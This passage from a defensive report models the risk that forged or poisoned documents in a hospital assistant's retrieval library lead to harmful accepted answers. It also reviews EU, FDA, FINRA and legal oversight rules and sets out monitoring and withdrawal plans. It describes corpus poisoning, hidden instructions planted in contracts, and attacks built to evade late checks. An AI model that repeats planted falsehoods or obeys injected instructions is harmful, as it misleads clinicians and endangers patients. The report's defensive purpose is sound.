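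With apparent support: 0.001 × 0.078 × 15/23 ≈ 0.000051

Without it: 0.001 × 0.078 × 2/25 ≈ 0.000006

These are about 5 and 0.6 harmful acceptances per 100,000 questions. A hospital whose pharmacists ask 200 questions a day would have almost four a year at the first rate and about one every two years at the second. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Retrieved | Harmful answer | Accepted | Harmful acceptances per 100,000 questions |
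|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | 7.8% | 65.2% | 5.1 |
| No citation seems to support the answer | 0.1% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 0.6 |
| Model with the lowest CHER in MPIB's main results | 0.1% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 1.0 |
| Model with the highest CHER | 0.1% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 42 |
| Retrieval ten times as common | 1% | 7.8% | 65.2% | 51 |
| Retrieval on every question | 100% | 7.8% | 65.2% | 5,087 |

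Halving any factor halves the estimate, so the hospital should first work on the factor it can reduce most for a given effort. It should also measure the retrieval rate, which it knows least about. The assumed rate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is more than the variation between models or between readers.

The retrieval rate depends on the chance that the library contains a poisoned document and the share of questions that retrieve it. Testers can measure that share by adding harmless marked documents to a copy of the library. The chance that the library contains a poisoned document depends on whether anyone attacks, which testing can't measure, so the hospital can only judge it from the source inventory and known incidents.

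### Why the result is not a forecast

The inputs come from different settings. MPIB's poisoned passages mostly concern research evidence and guidelines, while CORA's mistakes were unintentional, concerned skin disease and involved a different model. Lee and colleagues describe MPIB's absolute rates as "controlled estimates" and note that its labels come from reading answers, not from following patients. Two other judge models agreed with the main one in only 75.0% and 78.5% of cases on whether an indirect answer was severely harmful. The 7.8% represents only 5 of 64 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 17%.

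The third factor could be too low or too high. The cases from Chanda and colleagues include only physicians who first answered correctly, and a pharmacist with no answer of their own might accept a false one more often. On the other hand, accepting a false answer may not lead to an injury, because a nurse may notice the error or a blood test may reveal it.

An average also doesn't show whom an attack affects. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a rarely used drug, and someone plants a forged leaflet that the search retrieves for every question about it. The average retrieval rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the result is still 5 per 100,000 questions, but for questions about that drug the result is 5 per 100. An attacker would choose such a subject, so the hospital should calculate the risk separately for rare drugs and for questions with only one source.

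A convincing forgery can also raise the last two factors together. Imagine that half of all retrieved forgeries are crude and half are convincing:

| Type of forgery | Harmful answer | Accepted if harmful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2% | 8% | 0.16% |
| Convincing | 14% | 65% | 9.1% |
| Simple average | 8% | 36.5% | 4.6% |

The true rate is 4.6%, higher than the 2.9% found by multiplying the two averages, because most harmful answers come from the convincing forgeries that readers also accept. The reader test described earlier avoids this underestimate because it uses answers from the hospital's own poisoned documents.

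### The EU AI Act on oversight and security

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight and security for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

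Many document-grounded tools will not be high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping a court research and interpret the law, but it does not list private contract review or staff questions about a bank's policies. A hospital's assistant could be high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for such devices where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

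The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. In the randomised trial in Pakistan, every physician had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly rather than only require awareness of it. Article 14 sets no minimum for relative self-reliance (RSR) and requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification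 systems. A hospital that wants a second pharmacist to check risky answers therefore has to make that rule itself.

The text of *Article 15* on the European Commission's website requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but does not mention prompt injection or a poisoned corpus. Hidden instructions planted by a stranger easily fit the general rule, but a forged leaflet containing only false statements fits less clearly, because the model is working as intended when it repeats what the leaflet says. A regulator could still treat the unchecked upload route as the vulnerability. It is also unclear whether the rule covers an employee with upload rights.

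Article 15 separately requires resilience to errors and faults, which could cover an outdated guideline that no attacker planted. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended output. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to measure it with poisoned documents, so a buyer who wants that test has to ask for it.

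Article 26, which the July amendments left unchanged, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. These duties start on the same dates as Articles 14 and 15.

If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules take effect, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a publicly run hospital should find out whether that deadline applies to it.

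Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires every organisation that provides or uses AI in the EU to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The July amendments softened the duty, so an employer doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of this duty began in August 2026.

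### The FDA and advice that clinicians can review

In the United States, the binding text is a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that Congress added in 2016. It exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
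2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient details or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these criteria. The guidance creates no legal duties by itself. The FDA issued two versions in January 2026, so a buyer should check that a supplier's legal analysis uses the one dated 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, covers the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance.

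Citations help a tool meet the fourth criterion, but users can review a forged leaflet as easily as a genuine one. The FDA's reading of the second criterion protects better against forgery, because the agency expects sources such as guidelines and studies to have been independently verified as accurate, complete and supported by evidence.

In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can avoid FDA enforcement, but not if it uses information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Adding open web search to a guideline assistant could therefore change its legal status and let more people attack it.

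The National Law Review reports that the FDA now also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can really review the advice. In another example from the guidance, the FDA still oversees a tool that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours, but not a similar tool for longer-term risk. A hospital should be cautious about claiming the exemption for questions that pharmacists answer while a patient waits.

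According to the law firm Katten, the software should also show the professional relevant patient details and what is known and unknown. Showing disagreement between sources would help meet this expectation.

### Brokerage firms and lawyers

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, reminded them in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its existing rules apply whatever technology they use. It has no separate rulebook for language models. The binding duties come from rules such as Rule 3110, which requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In the notice, FINRA advises firms that use a language model in that system to address the model's accuracy and reliability and the integrity of its data.

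FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 more specifically suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs for errors. These are suggestions, but a firm that ignored them might find it harder to defend its supervision as reasonable. FINRA's rules cover a bank's brokerage arm, not the bank itself, which answers to banking regulators.

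Lawyers' binding duties come from court rules and the professional conduct rules of each jurisdiction. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains that lawyers remain responsible for work they produce with AI, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task.

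Courts have punished lawyers who skipped this step. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could be referred to their regulator or face contempt of court proceedings.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained more than 700 cases by the end of 2025, and the total has risen since. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer.

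Nearly all these cases concern hallucination, and looking up the citations in an official database would have exposed most of the errors. That check would not catch a hidden instruction in a counterparty's contract, because the instruction leaves no fake citation. A court might be more lenient with a lawyer whom an opponent had deceived this way, but the lawyer would still have to show what they checked.

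| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Binding | Applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and users of any AI system | Yes | Yes |
| US device law, as amended in 2016 | Makers of medical software | Yes | Yes |
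| FDA guidance on decision support | Makers of medical software | No | Yes, as advice |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms | Yes | Yes |
| FINRA's notice and oversight report | US brokerage firms | No | Yes, as advice |
| Court and professional conduct rules | Lawyers | Yes | Yes |
| Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers | No | Yes, as advice |

### The evidence file

None of these rules sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum RSR, so the organisation has to choose its own limits and will need records to justify them. Zhou recommends designing tests so that their results can also support safety arguments and audits. A hospital can collect these results in one file that a newcomer could follow.

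| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Source inventory | Who can write to each source, who checks it, and the date of the last review |
| Attack tests | Model version, settings, poisoned documents, clean controls, attack success rate, CHER and invalid grades |
| Reader tests | Number and type of readers, RAIR, RSR, accepted wrong answers and time per question |
| Change record | Each change to the model, instructions, search settings or library, with the tests that followed |
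| Answer logs | The question, retrieved passages and their versions, the answer, and whether the reader opened a citation |
| Incident record | Each report, its cause, the people affected and the response |
| Risk decision | The three factors and their sources, the limits chosen, who accepted the risk, and the next review date |

Test results should include counts as well as percentages. An RSR of 35% from 23 cases is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 300. The file should also include failed tests, because a reviewer who sees only the successes can't tell how many attempts were made.

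Logs can contain patients' details, and Zhou counts keeping sensitive prompts beyond the authorised period as a separate privacy risk. But if the hospital kept logs only for the EU's six-month minimum, it couldn't use them to investigate a wrong dose a year later. The hospital could delete patients' details early and keep the passage versions, the answer and a protected case number for longer.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

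The time a poisoned document stays in the library matters as much as the other factors. If q questions a day retrieve it and it stays for d days, the expected number of harmful acceptances is

q × d × P(H | R) × P(A | R and H)

If two questions a day retrieve a forged leaflet, and the earlier rates of 7.8% and 15 in 23 still apply, the expected number over 30 days is about three. If the hospital finds and removes the leaflet within three days, the expected number is 0.3. Removing the leaflet ten times sooner therefore reduces the expected number as much as using a model that gives a tenth as many harmful answers.

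Staff need an easy way to report a doubtful answer. A button beside each answer could send the question, the retrieved passages and the answer to a named pharmacist, who replies within a day. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends escalating answers that affect safety, money, legal position or security to a qualified person or trusted source. The hospital should decide in advance who will notify the supplier and the authorities. For instance, if the tool is a medical device in the United States, the hospital must report to the FDA, within 10 working days, any death that the device may have caused.

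Reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. To find others, a pharmacist could compare 50 randomly chosen answers a week with an independent reference. If a year of checks (2,600 answers) found no severe errors, the true average rate of such errors would probably be below about 0.12%. The sample could still miss the effects of a forgery about one rare drug, so part of it should come from questions about rare drugs and answers based on a single recent document.

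The organisation should agree on the triggers for withdrawal before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the tool running.

| Trigger | Immediate step | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved document turns out to be forged | Remove it and stop answers on its subject | Trace every answer that used it and fix the check it passed |
| A severely wrong answer affects a patient | Stop answers to that type of question | Use the log to find the cause |
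| The attack suite produces more severe answers after an update | Return to the previous version | Have clinicians grade the new answers |
| RSR falls below the agreed minimum | Require an independent check of high-risk answers | Repeat the test with other readers |
| Logs are missing or incomplete | Stop the whole tool | Restore logging and test it |

An unexpected failure deserves investigation even if a quick fix seems to work. Goh and colleagues recommend escalating a model that fails a late check after passing all the earlier ones, because the failure may indicate an attack designed to avoid detection.

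One named person on each shift should be able to stop the tool without waiting for a committee. Pharmacists need an alternative, such as a direct link to the regulator's drug register, or the person in charge may hesitate to stop the tool. After stopping it, staff should use the logs to find and contact everyone who received an affected answer, starting with those whose patients are still taking the drug.
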